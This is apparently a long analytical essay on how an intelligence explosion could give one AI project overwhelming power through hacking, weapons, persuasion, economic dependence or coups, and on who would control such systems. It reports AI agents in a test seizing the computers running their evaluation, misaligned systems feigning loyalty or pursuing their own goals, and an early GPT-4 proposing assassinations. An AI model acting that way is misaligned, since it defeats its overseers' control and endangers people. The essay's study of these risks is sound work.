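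To see how fast progress might become, Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of training efficiency then raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. Software improvements currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, the second takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's progress at today's rate takes about five weeks.

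The timing depends on more than r. If λ were 1, the usual ceiling, and β were proportionally lower, r would be unchanged but reaching the tenfold pace would take about 23 months. If the doublings kept shortening as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, infinitely many would fit into 19 months. That is impossible, so the equation must stop holding at some point, which might come before the tenfold mark. The calculation may also underestimate early progress, because it starts at today's pace and leaves out any immediate jump from replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of artificial ones.

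### What could slow it down?

Computing power is probably the most serious obstacle, because researchers need chips to test their ideas and a software loop doesn't add any. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express how far more thinking can make up for fewer experiments as σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. If σ is above 1, a project with enough AI researchers can get by with its existing chips. If σ is below 1, useful research effort has a ceiling however many researchers the project adds. An intelligence explosion would then require discoveries to make further discoveries so much easier that human researchers alone could have set one off.

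Nobody has settled which case applies. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow along with the biggest training runs. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and AI systems might get better at this.

Ho and Whitfill also consider an intermediate case, in which adding researchers always helps, but helps less if the number of chips stays fixed. They estimate that about two thirds of research spending goes on computing power. Under these assumptions, fixing the number of chips cuts r to a third of its value, which lowers their central estimates to between 0.4 and 0.6.

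The compute bottleneck is the best argument against a self-reinforcing explosion, but it is a weaker argument against a large lead. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a standard formula in which chips limit progress, with a σ of about 0.83. In that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would still make software progress about 30 times faster, so a tenfold speedup is well within the limit.

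Tasks that AI can't yet do are another limit, as they are in alignment research. Tadepalli adds them to the growth equation and finds that an explosion requires AI systems both to become cheaper to run and to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. Tadepalli estimates how quickly they will do so from METR's measure of the length of task (in human working time) that the best AI systems complete half the time. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and on Tadepalli's assumptions each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people.

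The resulting return is 3.45, above the threshold of 1, but the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, though Tadepalli warns that this doesn't mean there is a 49% chance of an explosion. The calculation leaves out shortages of chips for training and experiments, and METR's tasks are easy to score, so the result may not hold for conceptual research.

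Data could also run short. According to Chan and colleagues, internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Developers have worked around this in mathematics and coding by training models on problems with checkable answers. AI research has many such problems but biology has fewer, so a leading project's systems might improve quickly at AI research and more slowly at biology.

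Training runs also take time, and the largest can last three months or more. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the loop the "generation time", and proves that progress can't become infinite within a finite period unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, which he thinks is very unlikely. Developers can shorten a cycle by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* suggests that more efficient algorithms could keep shortening training runs. But Ord expects the cycle to reach some minimum length.

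If each cycle of self-improvement takes a fixed time, progress can't become infinite, but the gap between the leader and a follower can still widen. Suppose each cycle takes three months and increases the system's ability by the square of its current level. Starting from 1, the leader's ability reaches 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806 by the end of a year. A follower one cycle behind has half the leader's ability after the first cycle and one forty-third of it after the fourth. The figures are only an illustration, but they show why Ord thinks self-improvement would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

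METR (2026) lists most of these obstacles in a research note but doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. METR can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### A follower three months behind

Suppose a follower reaches every milestone exactly three months after the leader. At today's pace, it is three months of progress behind. If the leader's pace over those three months averages ten times today's, the follower is 30 months of present-day progress behind, though the calendar gap is still three months. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months at today's pace, three months of progress multiplies it by about 1.6 and 30 months by about 100. If the gain is in the computing power needed to run AI researchers, the leader could run about 100 of them for every one the follower could run on the same number of chips.

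In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, also thinks there is a good chance that a company a few months ahead when AI systems match human researchers would quickly develop systems vastly more powerful than any competitor's.

The gap would take time to open. On Chan and colleagues' schedule, the project three months behind the leader would trail by six months of present-day progress after a year, and by 17 months when the leader first reached ten times today's pace. The gap would reach 30 months only if the leader then held that pace for about three months or exceeded it.

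The follower might steal the leader's latest model and the code that produced it, which would close the gap immediately. Stealing a three-month-old version would be useless, since the follower already has something equally good. Even with the latest version, the follower would need enough chips to keep up. If λ is 1 and it has half as many chips as the leader, it would then progress at half the leader's speed.

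Followers can also catch up by imitation, learning from the leader's products, published papers and former employees, but this takes longer. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that freely downloadable models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If imitation still took four months when the leader was moving ten times as fast as today, imitators would be 40 months of present-day progress behind. The leader could also make copying harder by not releasing its best systems.

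A follower can also buy more chips. In the growth equation, it matches the leader's rate of improvement when

$$\frac{C_F}{C_L} = \left(\frac{A_L}{A_F}\right)^{1-1/r}$$

where $C_F$ and $C_L$ are the computing power that the follower and the leader use to run their AI researchers, and $A_F$ and $A_L$ are the quality of their software. If r is 1.39, as in Chan and colleagues' projection, a follower three months behind at today's pace needs only about 14% more computing power than the leader. Once the leader's software is 100 times better, the follower needs 3.6 times as much just to stop the gap from growing. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r put that figure anywhere from about two to nine. A well-funded rival or a large state could therefore stay in the race for a while, but only if it bought the chips early.

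If r is below 1, the leader's advantage fades even if nobody steals or buys anything. For example, if λ = 0.8 and β = 1, then r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. If automation immediately makes the leader ten times as fast, a follower that automates three months later will be 22 months of present-day progress behind at that point. Six months after that, both projects are slowing down and the gap is only nine months, because the leader has already used up the easy ideas that the follower is still finding. The leader would have a large advantage for less than a year, which might still be long enough to do something drastic.

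### Spending the lead on safety

Whoever controls an automated alignment researcher has to decide how to divide its labour between alignment and capabilities. Work on one takes chips and time away from the other, except when a method helps both.

If λ is 1, the leader would halve its speed by putting half its labour into alignment. At today's pace, a rival that put all its labour into capabilities would then close a three-month lead in six months. A leader with much better software could divert more labour while still matching the rival's speed. The equation for matching that speed also gives the share it can divert, assuming equal computing power. With r at 1.39, that share is 12% if the leader's software is 1.6 times better than the follower's, and 72% if it is 100 times better.

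A leader who believed this calculation would be tempted to race first and work on safety later, when it seemed to require less sacrifice. That plan fails if the systems become dangerous before the lead becomes large. It also fails if r is below 1, because the lead is then already shrinking and diverting any labour makes it shrink faster.

A cautious leader might instead keep pace with its rivals until further progress became too dangerous, then stop capabilities research and put every copy of its system to work on alignment. According to a rough calculation from 2023, if a developer trained a language model for a year on a quarter of the world's AI chips at the time, those chips could then run enough copies of the model to produce about 20 million tokens a second.

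The calculation assumes that 100 tokens are worth one second of a human researcher's work, and that each artificial researcher runs ten parallel streams at 50 tokens a second each. It would then work five times as fast as a person, day and night, and so do 15 months of human work in one month. The published result is that each month of lead provides the work of 15,000 people for 15 months, but the assumptions imply about 40,000 people, since each artificial researcher uses 500 tokens a second. With either figure, a three-month pause would provide almost four years of work by a very large research community.

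The rate of 100 tokens per second of research was largely a guess, but it now looks cautious, because the test that Chan and colleagues used works out at about 17 tokens per second. Even at 100, OpenAI's chips could support about 3.5 million AI researchers, towards the low end of Chan and colleagues' range. A shortage of labour is therefore unlikely to be the main problem with a pause. The shortage of human attention would matter more, because it would be far worse with millions of AI researchers to supervise. The leader would also have to recognise when to stop, and keep paying for its chips while holding back its best product.

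Pausing also uses up the lead. A leader that is three months ahead can pause for only three months before the follower catches up. This is true even when the lead is worth 30 months of present-day progress, because a follower on the same path covers that distance in three months too. Acceleration can therefore make a three-month lead much more powerful without allowing a longer pause. Better systems would get more alignment research done in those three months, but any step that needs human judgement or a long experiment would have no more time than before.

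So a controller can't use its whole lead for safety and also keep it as a source of power. This is partly good news for defenders of automated alignment research, because a project that pauses for as long as it safely can will no longer be far ahead when it resumes. But it also gives a nervous leader a reason to pause for less time than it should, or to look for ways to slow the follower down.

### How close are the leading developers?

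In June 2026, Cotra judged that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within a few months of one another and had been for about two years. Public rankings support this assessment. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis revised its index of model ability in January, OpenAI was narrowly ahead of Anthropic and Google (The Decoder, *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie*). By June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was about five points ahead of the best rival model (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much for 5.7 percent more performance*).

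Google's Gemini 4 Carbon later took the lead, and Anthropic regained it in November with Claude Fable 5.2, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. All three companies released new flagship models within ten days of one another that month, going by the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

All three companies already use AI heavily in their own research, yet none has begun to pull away, at least in public. This counts against the idea that any degree of automation gives the leader a runaway advantage, but it provides little evidence about full automation, when r would start to matter.

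Rankings also cover only the models that outsiders can test. Companies use their new systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without anyone outside noticing. If research moved ten times as fast as it does today, a company that held back a model for six weeks would be hiding 60 weeks of progress at today's pace.

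## How could a research lead become overwhelming power over others?

Premise 3 of the objection is that whoever controls the project can turn better AI into power over other people. Tom Davidson of Forethought, in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, listed the abilities that matter most for this: designing weapons, controlling military systems, persuasion, political strategy and hacking. Christiano and Wiblin give nearly the same list in their introduction to Christiano's 2026 lectures on how a misaligned AI might take over, and a human controller could use the same abilities. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* adds wealth. But a project whose software becomes 100 times better than anyone else's still has the same offices, staff and government. All of these routes to power also require something that better AI doesn't provide by itself, such as factories, an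 audience, paying customers or a way into other people's computers.

### Cyber operations

Hacking is probably the fastest way for a research lead to lead to power, because it needs no factories. An attacker who wants power, not just secrets, has to enter many important networks, stay hidden, disrupt them at a chosen moment and stop their owners from restoring them. According to CNAS (2025), an American defence think tank, sophisticated attacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of labour. That helps explain why cyberattacks played only a modest part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine, although many experts had expected a sweeping cyber offensive.

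Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, gives three reasons why cyberattacks have rarely had large and lasting effects. Attackers can't confidently predict what an attack will do, government secrecy rules hinder them, and they have too few experts to run sophisticated attacks at scale. Sulmeyer expects AI to help most with the shortage of experts.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that this shortage is already easing. In April 2026, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model took over a small, weakly defended simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had finished the 32-step attack, which AISI estimated would take a person about 20 hours.

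By December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported success on a much harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An older OpenAI model never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, 10,000 attempts would cost about $1.7 million.

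The test left out much of what makes a real attack difficult. The network had automated protection but no security team to notice the intruder and respond, and a configuration error let the models start further inside than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, though this matters less here because a controller could do the same. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The result also does not show that a model could evade a capable security team. In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) had found that leading systems were far from reliable attackers and left warning signs when facing defences. The December results supersede the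 finding about reliability but provide little evidence about the warning signs, because nobody was defending the network.

Outside the laboratory, AI has mostly made familiar attacks cheaper. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. But IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that these attacks exploited known weaknesses and were within reach of ordinary hackers. Only their speed, persistence and low cost were new. In November, an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British state benefits, left some services offline for a week or more, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. Regular benefit payments continued. The prime minister called the attack AI-enabled, although investigators haven't publicly named the tools.

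A controller with a large lead could do much more damage than this. Chan and colleagues think a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. A secret method of breaking encryption would be especially valuable, because its owner could read rivals' messages without alerting them. CBS News reports that the US National Security Agency already describes AI companies' discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, as a "significant threat" to systems that protect important information.

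At the pace of early 2026, though, a few months' lead gave little advantage. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. A model three months ahead could therefore handle tasks about 1.6 times as long. The next two leading models beat that trend, and an intelligence explosion would beat it by much more. Even then, an attacker who planned to disable an army's communications in one morning would need to know that all of the army's systems would fail and stay down, and couldn't rehearse on the real army.

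### New weapons

Cotra thinks a company with exclusive use of a vast superintelligent workforce could plausibly develop weapons that threatened the American military, and do so rapidly. The company would have to design the weapon, test it, obtain the materials, build a production line and make enough copies to pose that threat. AI can greatly speed up design, but Chan and colleagues point out that even superhuman systems might have to wait for experiments, specialised supply chains and regulators.

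Suppose a weapon normally takes five years to design, two to test and three to produce. If AI makes design 100 times faster and testing twice as fast but leaves production unchanged, the total falls from ten years to about four. In this invented example, production takes up most of the remaining time. A follower that reaches the same design ability three months later could have the same weapon about three months after the leader, provided it has the factories. The leader's large advantage in research would then give it only a brief monopoly on the weapon.

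A company would also struggle to hide the work. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours. AI could replace many of the scientists and administrators, but people or machines would still have to handle the materials, and suppliers would notice large orders.

Better software for existing weapons would avoid much of the delay. A state with thousands of drones could make them more effective overnight by installing a better control system, as long as the drones had suitable computers and sensors. This would help an army far more than it would help an AI company, because the army already has weapons to upgrade.

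New production methods could also shorten the delay. Chan and colleagues mention atom-by-atom manufacturing among the technologies that an intelligence explosion might bring forward, and Yudkowsky's self-replicating machines would need something similar. Nobody has built such a system, and no test comparable to AISI's measures how close AI is to designing one. The case for a rapid weapons breakthrough is therefore much more speculative than the case for better hacking.

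### Persuading the public and officials

The boldest claims about persuasion go well beyond the evidence. Cotra considers propaganda that could persuade people of virtually anything, and 80,000 Hours suggests that an actor with a huge advantage might talk others into giving up power. Experiments have found real but much smaller effects.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in Britain discuss political issues with AI models for about nine minutes on average. The average conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position on a 100-point scale of agreement, compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points.

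AI can also beat skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI systems against 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. They could send long replies full of factual claims almost instantly, and when the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than coached debaters. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), AI conversations shifted opinion about one and a half times as far as human persuasion.

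Most of this effect fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 of the people in the debater study and its companion experiments five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could easily have been chance. A controller who arranged one such conversation with a tenth of a country's adults would therefore have shifted average opinion by only about 0.2 points several months later. That might matter in a very close election but wouldn't give anyone control of a country. Repeated conversations might achieve more, but the researchers paid their participants to talk for a median of 14 minutes, and few people would give a political campaign that much attention without being paid.

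Actions are a better measure of power than opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people. A conversation with an AI lasting about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But signing a petition is easy, and the effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. AI may be better at getting sympathisers to act than at persuading opponents to do anything demanding.

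Researchers have run similar tests on voters. Brief chats with an AI moved voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. But those voters knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effect may not carry over to real campaigns.

A large research lead might not add much to these effects. In the 2025 study of 76,977 people, Hackenburg and colleagues predicted that training a model with 100 times more computing power would make it only 3.2 points more persuasive, so a hundredfold lead in training efficiency might add about as much. Later training made a slightly larger difference, 3.5 points between two versions of the same model, but developers who are behind can use such methods too. One of these methods made a small open model as persuasive as a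 version of GPT-4o, which was a leading commercial model at the time. These estimates may not apply to a system much cleverer than any person, and nobody has been able to test one.

A controller might need to persuade only a few officials, such as a general deciding whether to obey an order. Chan and colleagues list targeted persuasion of decision-makers as a threat to existing institutions. The experiments don't test this, because their participants were talking to a stranger and had little at stake, whereas an official has advisers, legal duties and a career to lose.

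Suspicion might protect officials to some extent. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people find chatbots less convincing when they think the chatbots are biased. Knowing that a message comes from AI may not be enough, since *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found no significant difference in persuasiveness when readers were told this.

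Supplying the general's AI adviser would probably work better than arguing with the general. The supplier could influence which options the adviser mentioned and which facts it left out, day after day, without obviously trying to persuade the general. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar concern about public debate, where the suppliers of persuasive AI can decide which positions it will argue for even if everyone has equal access to it.

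### Economic weight

A controller could also try to buy influence. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of world income, and no company earns as much as 1%. A company that started at 1% and doubled its share every year would need more than four and a half years to reach a quarter. Even very good AI would take time to earn that much, because customers have to reorganise their work around it and much of the economy is physical work that software can't do.

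The controller also has to choose between selling its best system and keeping it secret. Selling it brings in the most money but gives customers, possibly including rivals, much of the same advantage. If the controller keeps the system secret, it has to earn money indirectly, for instance by trading shares or inventing products, and large unexplained profits would attract attention.

Governments can tax a company, break it up or take it over long before it earns a quarter of the world's income. But if a government got most of its revenue from AI companies, it would presumably hesitate to punish them. 80,000 Hours warns that it would also lose its financial reason to look after its citizens, which is that healthy and contented people work more productively and pay more tax.

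### Protection that only the leader can provide

A controller could gain power without attacking or deceiving anyone. Cotra argued in June 2026 that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already rely on AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Auditors may need it to detect automated fraud, and the police may need it to stop assassins who use intelligent drones.

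If one company's system became vastly better than every other, nothing else could defend against it. People might have to rely on Claude to protect them from Claude, as Cotra puts it. The police and the army would then depend on the company that controlled the system. If the company had trained the system to follow the chief executive instead of the normal chain of command, the government would in effect be run by double agents. Even if the company behaved honestly, it could have great influence, because it could raise its price, attach conditions or threaten to withdraw the system.

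The company's influence would depend on the kind of protection it provided. A bank that the company had helped to repair a software flaw would keep the repair, but the company could stop guarding a bank's network if its system did so continuously. Customers could also switch suppliers while a rival's system was nearly as good. A government might keep a second supplier, but that would only help if the second system could cope with an attack by the first.

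The company would also depend on the government, at least at first, for electricity, legal protection and permission to operate. In a comment on Cotra's essay, a reader called Linch thought it more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalise AI companies. That would address the danger of a company becoming too powerful, but the government would then control the same system, and citizens and foreign countries would have no independent defence against it.

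An automated alignment researcher might produce the only reliable defence against misaligned AI. Sharing that defence could be responsible, but its users might still come to depend on the project that supplies it, especially if the defence needs constant updates.

### Rulers who need fewer people

Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but was giving his own views, argued in September 2026 that this need has been the basic limit on political power. Soldiers and police have to use force for the ruler, officials have to run the state, and people have to work and pay taxes. If enough of them refuse, the ruler can't govern, so they all have some bargaining power.

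Ball fears that automation may end this bargain. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers, AI systems could do the work of officials, and data centres could provide the revenue that now comes from human labour. People might still vote, but rulers would have little practical need to listen to them.

This would make power easier to keep, but a company without an army would still need a way to gain it. A government could benefit much sooner, because it already commands soldiers and could gradually replace them with machines. Someone inside that government or the company might also turn the machines against everyone else.

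Ball's worry would fully apply only if automation were very extensive. Governments funded mainly by oil already depend less on taxpayers, but they still need soldiers who will obey them. Robot soldiers would need mechanics, fuel and spare parts, so the people who supply and maintain them could still refuse to help. Even complete automation would remove only the domestic limits on a ruler, who would still have to deal with foreign armies.

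### Obstacles to a decisive advantage

Nuclear weapons are probably the greatest obstacle to dominating other major states. An attacker would have to prevent almost all retaliation before it could dictate terms. If its enemy has 200 warheads and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of stopping each one, there is an 87% chance that at least one gets through. A flaw in the enemy's command system might let the attacker disable all the warheads at once, but the attacker would risk its own cities by relying on it. The enemy could also strike early if it feared losing its deterrent.

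Nuclear deterrence is much less useful against gradual influence. No government is likely to launch missiles because a foreign company protects its banks or advises its ministers. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally would also have less protection against direct threats.

A private company's more immediate problem is that its own government can send in the police. Its data centres are large and use huge amounts of electricity, and its staff are subject to the law. To escape government control, the company would have to hide its abilities until the government could no longer stop it, or become so useful that the government didn't dare intervene. Shutting down an AI system may be harder than it sounds, as Christiano and Wiblin warn, particularly if copies are already running elsewhere. Police raids also offer no protection if the government itself controls the AI.

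Rivals may also catch up. *RangeFactory* (2026) tested AI models on 1,148 simulated network attacks. The Chinese model Kimi-K3 succeeded in 55.7% of them when it had fairly full information about the task, and in 15.4% when it had the least. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that most assessments predict China will match the best American cyber models within a year, if it hasn't already. Catching up that quickly would limit an advantage at today's pace of progress, but perhaps not during an intelligence explosion.

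Defenders have the advantage in some fields. Software owners can use AI to find and repair flaws before anyone attacks. Chan and colleagues think defences against hacking could improve as fast as the threats, and that advances in fields that favour defence might make the world more stable. But organisations have to install the repairs, and the NCSC now advises them to deal with weaknesses within hours, not days. Biology is more worrying, because a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time.

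### Which advantages are more likely?

Chan and colleagues argue that existing checks on power work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outperform everyone else. A leader could weaken those checks without gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

A temporary advantage in spying and sabotage looks the most likely, because it requires little more than software and computing power. It might last only until defenders fixed the flaws being exploited or rivals developed similar systems, but a few months could be enough to steal important secrets or set back a competitor. Dependence on a leading company is also quite likely, since governments and businesses may choose to rely on it for their own protection. The company could then negotiate regulation from a strong position, even though it had no weapons and the government could still legally shut it down.

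A state that controlled the leading project would probably gain more than a company would. It already has an army, a tax system and access to factories, so better AI would add to power it knows how to use. It might be able to dominate its own population or pressure weaker countries well before it could defeat another nuclear-armed state.

To gain a decisive strategic advantage, the leader would have to overcome several obstacles at roughly the same time. It would need a large lead, a way to neutralise nuclear retaliation and enough physical force to make its threats credible. A company would also have to keep its own government from intervening. But success on one route could help with the others. Hacking might provide weapon designs, for example, and wealth could pay for factories. Multiplying the separate chances of success would therefore underestimate the danger.

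On the evidence available by December 2026, premise 3 is plausible for a state with a very large lead but doubtful for a company acting alone. Rapid automation of factories would make it more plausible for both.

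## Who would control the system, and does solving alignment make that control more dangerous?

Premise 4 of the objection is that someone controls the system and therefore holds whatever power it brings. Someone can control the system without having the legal right to give it orders. If a company owns a system that secretly follows a foreign spy's instructions, the spy controls it.

The main candidates for control of the system are the company as an institution, its chief executive or a few other insiders, its government, a thief who has copied the system, and the system itself. Control could pass from one to another without outsiders noticing.

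### From the company to its chief executive

Many people inside an AI company now share control of its systems, because the chief executive can't train a model alone. Engineers write the training code, other engineers check it, and any of them can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. If AI systems replaced the engineers, the chief executive would need far fewer people to cooperate, and could gain sole control of the company's systems even though its board and rules stayed the same.

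*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how security rules meant to prevent misuse could speed this up. Employees of the leading companies can use models with few safeguards against dangerous requests months before the public gets a more restricted version. As models become more dangerous, companies will probably let fewer employees use the unrestricted version. But a chief executive could demand an exemption, perhaps by arguing that restrictions slow down important work, and could then have abilities that nobody else has.

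A government could take control of the system openly by nationalising the company, or quietly by demanding access on grounds of national security. Either way, the system would be much more dangerous if a president alone had authority over it than if the courts and the legislature did too.

Davidson and colleagues think such a person is more likely to start out wanting only a little more power than planning to become a dictator. One motive they mention is the belief that not seizing power would lead to a global catastrophe. The head of an alignment research project could sincerely believe this if a careless rival were close behind.

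### A thief, or the system itself

A thief would need the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks that a developer who held back a very powerful system for safety reasons would have a good chance of losing it, or the techniques for building it, to a leak or a theft. A safety pause therefore carries a hidden risk, because it gives thieves more time. The developer's safeguards would help little after a theft, since a skilled thief could train them away. A thief who also had the developer's alignment methods could make the system reliably obey them.

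A misaligned system would control itself if it pursued its own goals and followed instructions only when that suited those goals. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Wiblin (2026) reports that Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Part of Christiano's evidence is an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the group of computers running their evaluation. He thinks the incident went almost the way a real takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't come to see people as obstacles or try to take over completely.

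In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) doubts that incidents like this are early signs of AI systems overthrowing governments by force. He worries more about poorly controlled AI in military settings, which could do great harm without taking over anything. His doubts are mainly about whether a misaligned system could seize military power, but such a system could control a company long before that. In the scenario he quotes from Cotra, rogue agents first come to run the AI company and the development of its future systems, and gain hard power only after governments and armies depend on those systems.

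### Why a reliable system is a better tool for seizing power

Solving alignment would make the system much less likely to end up controlling itself, but it would also make the system more useful to anyone else who might control it. *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* describes a future in which AI reliably does what its operators want, which would give them immense power because they would no longer need other people to carry out their plans.

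Suppose a conspirator needs 50 people for a plot, and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is less than 8%. If the conspirator could replace them with AI workers that each had a 1% chance of exposing the plot, the chance of keeping it secret would rise to about 61%. At 0.1% each, it would be 95%.

The conspirator's real odds might be even better, because 50 copies of one model don't make 50 independent choices. If one copy is willing to take part, the others probably are too. If all the copies always behaved alike, and each had a 5% chance of exposing the plot, it would stay secret 95% of the time. The conspirator might therefore not need a perfectly obedient system.

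A seriously misaligned system is less useful for staging a coup, since it might ruin the attempt or take power for itself. Davidson and colleagues think people would be less likely to attempt a coup with an obviously misaligned system. But people might still attempt one with a system that only pretended to be loyal, and the coup might succeed at first, before the system turned on them.

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call the general difficulty the "bad principal problem". The principal is whoever the system is aligned with. If the principal wants to misuse the system, better alignment makes the misuse more effective. They define alignment as doing what the developer intended, so an aligned chatbot should refuse to help a customer build a biological weapon if its developer doesn't want it to help, but alignment in this sense would give it no reason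 to refuse the developer.

An early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 shows how much the choice of principal matters. OpenAI first trained the model to be as helpful as possible to its users, and only later trained it to avoid harm. Between these two stages, a tester pretended to be a radical opponent of AI, and the model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field, whom it named. Guest and colleagues point out that this version was in some sense more aligned than the released one, because it did more of what its users asked.

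Guest and colleagues put the bad principal problem last in a list of four ways that alignment work could backfire, ordered roughly by expected harm, though they say they didn't try to rank the problems rigorously. Their main advice is to keep powerful AI away from malicious actors, for example by denying them large amounts of computing power. That advice is sensible for terrorists but much less useful if the bad principal runs the leading project or the government that regulates it.

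Another item on the list, the "dangerous valley problem", is that making a system somewhat safer can lead its developer to release it before it is safe enough for everyone else. Suppose a release would earn the developer $10 million and bring everyone else $10 million in benefits, while an accident would cost the developer $20 million and everyone else $180 million. The developer gains on average if the chance of an accident is below 50%, but society as a whole gains only if it is below 10%. An alignment method that cut the chance from 60% to 30% would make the release worthwhile for the developer, but the release would leave society $40 million worse off on average.

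The same reasoning applies to seizing power. A leader might accept a 30% chance that the system would be disloyal, because the leader would get most of the benefit if the attempt succeeded, while everyone would share the harm if it failed. Partial progress on alignment could therefore encourage someone to attempt a coup with a system that could well betray them.

### Would it be better to leave alignment unsolved?

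Some critics of alignment research conclude that researchers should keep their methods secret, or should stop trying to make AI more controllable. The usual reply is that a powerful system that nobody can control will end up with the power itself. A simple formula shows how both sides can be partly right:

$$R = (1-p)\,m + p\,h$$

Suppose there is a 60% chance of an AI takeover if developers don't solve alignment, and a 20% chance that a small group seizes power if they do. Raising the chance that they solve it from 50% to 70% then reduces the total risk of a takeover, by AI or by people, from 40% to 32%. The risk from misaligned AI falls from 30% to 18%, while the risk from people rises from 10% to 14%.

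These numbers are invented, but the result holds whenever m is greater than h, provided the two outcomes are equally bad. With these figures, rule by a small group would have to be more than three times as bad as an AI takeover before progress on alignment did more harm than good. Few people who take both dangers seriously seem to believe that. But the formula does support the objection to the research-first plan, because success at alignment increases the risk of rule by a small group, which alignment research can't remove by making systems more obedient.

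A better reply is that an aligned system doesn't have to obey one person. Its developer could train it to follow the law or ethical principles even when the chief executive told it not to. It would then do ordinary work reliably but would not reliably help with a conspiracy, which would lower h without raising m.

Whoever runs the project may not want a system with ethical principles. A method that could reliably instill such principles could probably also make the system follow its controller's instructions, which might be easier to specify. The controller could also defend obedience as the safer choice, since an obedient system lets people correct their mistakes. This is a reasonable argument for human control, but someone planning to misuse the system would make it too.

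Davidson and colleagues add that the right behaviour can be hard to define. In one of their scenarios, a country under threat hurries to replace its soldiers with robots and trains the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. In some circumstances they would carry out illegal orders. Even a robot that always put the law first might not know that an order was illegal, particularly if the people giving it had lied about recent events. A system that refuses orders must also rely on its own judgement, so its owner loses some control to it.

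### Loyalty in a workforce that trains its successors

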